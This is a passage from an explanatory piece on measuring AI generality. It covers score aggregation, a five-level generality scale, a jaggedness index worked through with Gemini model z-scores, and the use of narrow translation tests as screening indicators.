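The overall score also depends on how the ten scores are combined. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, and adding the scores lets the first partly make up for the second. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero.

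### Levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth without adding up scores. Above a level 0 for systems that can't do any task, they describe five levels:

| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
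| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

A dedicated translation engine would be at G.1 or G.2, depending on whether translating contracts and translating novels count as one task or two. Better translations alone would never move it to G.3. The scale separates breadth from skill, so ChatGPT-3.5 is two levels above AlphaGo even though it is far worse at Go.

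The levels are harder to apply near the top. To show that a system has reached G.4, a tester needs a list of the domains of human thought, and the result may depend on how finely the list divides them. A system that can do only science covers half of a list whose two entries are "science" and "art", but it covers 20 of 21 entries if the list divides science into twenty fields.

### Measuring unevenness

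Morris and colleagues measure how uneven a system's abilities are, or its jaggedness. Their jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the system's z-scores, which give its distance from the human average on each task:

J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

where z̄ is the mean of the z-scores. They work out the index for two Google models from their z-scores in mathematics (AIME 2025) and on visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

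| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores each lie about 1.5 from their mean, so J is 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro improved more on the puzzles than on mathematics, and J fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues interpret the drop as the model becoming smoother, though they present the calculation as a simplified example.

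With two tasks, J is half the gap between the scores, so it provides no information about the model's other abilities. If both models scored −2 on a third test, J would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would now be slightly more jagged.

The choice of tests also limits how smooth a model can look. A perfect score gives a z-score of +2.50 on one test and +1.57 on the other, so a model that answered everything correctly would have a J of 0.47, while a weaker model with a z-score of exactly 1 on both would have a J of 0.

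J doesn't measure breadth either. With ten tasks and z-scores limited to between −3 and +3, a translation engine that scores +3 on translation and −3 on the other nine has a J of 1.8. A system that scores +3 on five tasks and −3 on the other five has a J of 3, although it can do far more. The engine looks smoother because it is equally bad at nine of the ten tasks. Morris and colleagues also describe generality as a "floor", a baseline ability beneath a model's peaks. Reporting the lowest scores next to J would show that the engine has no such floor.

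### When a narrow test is a useful indicator

A narrow test can still help people decide what to examine next. Issaka and colleagues note that comprehensive benchmarks not produced by machine translation exist for fewer than 30 languages, while translation datasets cover about 200. They recommend translation as a first screening. A developer can run an inexpensive translation test in all of those languages, then write proper tests for the ones where the model seems weak. If the translation test wrongly flags a language, the developer does only a little extra testing.

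A test of one task can also help to compare general models, provided nobody has trained them specially for it. The tester should keep the questions private and measure how well models' scores on the test correlate with their scores on the tasks it is supposed to predict. Older correlations may not hold for new models, so the tester should repeat the measurement with each generation. Adding a few dedicated translation systems to the sample would show how badly the prediction fails for specialized systems.

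Failure at a task can be more informative than success. A generally intelligent system that has learned two languages well should be able to translate between them, so repeated failure is strong evidence against a claim of general intelligence. This applies only to languages the system has had a chance to learn, just as being unable to translate into Maasai doesn't show that a person who never had a chance to learn it lacks general intelligence.

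Success at one task is stronger evidence of general intelligence when the system had no special preparation for it. A tester could invent a language, give the system a grammar and a dictionary, and compare how quickly it learns the language with how quickly trained linguists do. A good result would show that the system can learn a language from instructions, which a high score in French doesn't show. To support a claim of general intelligence, the tester would still have to find out whether the system can also learn other things.
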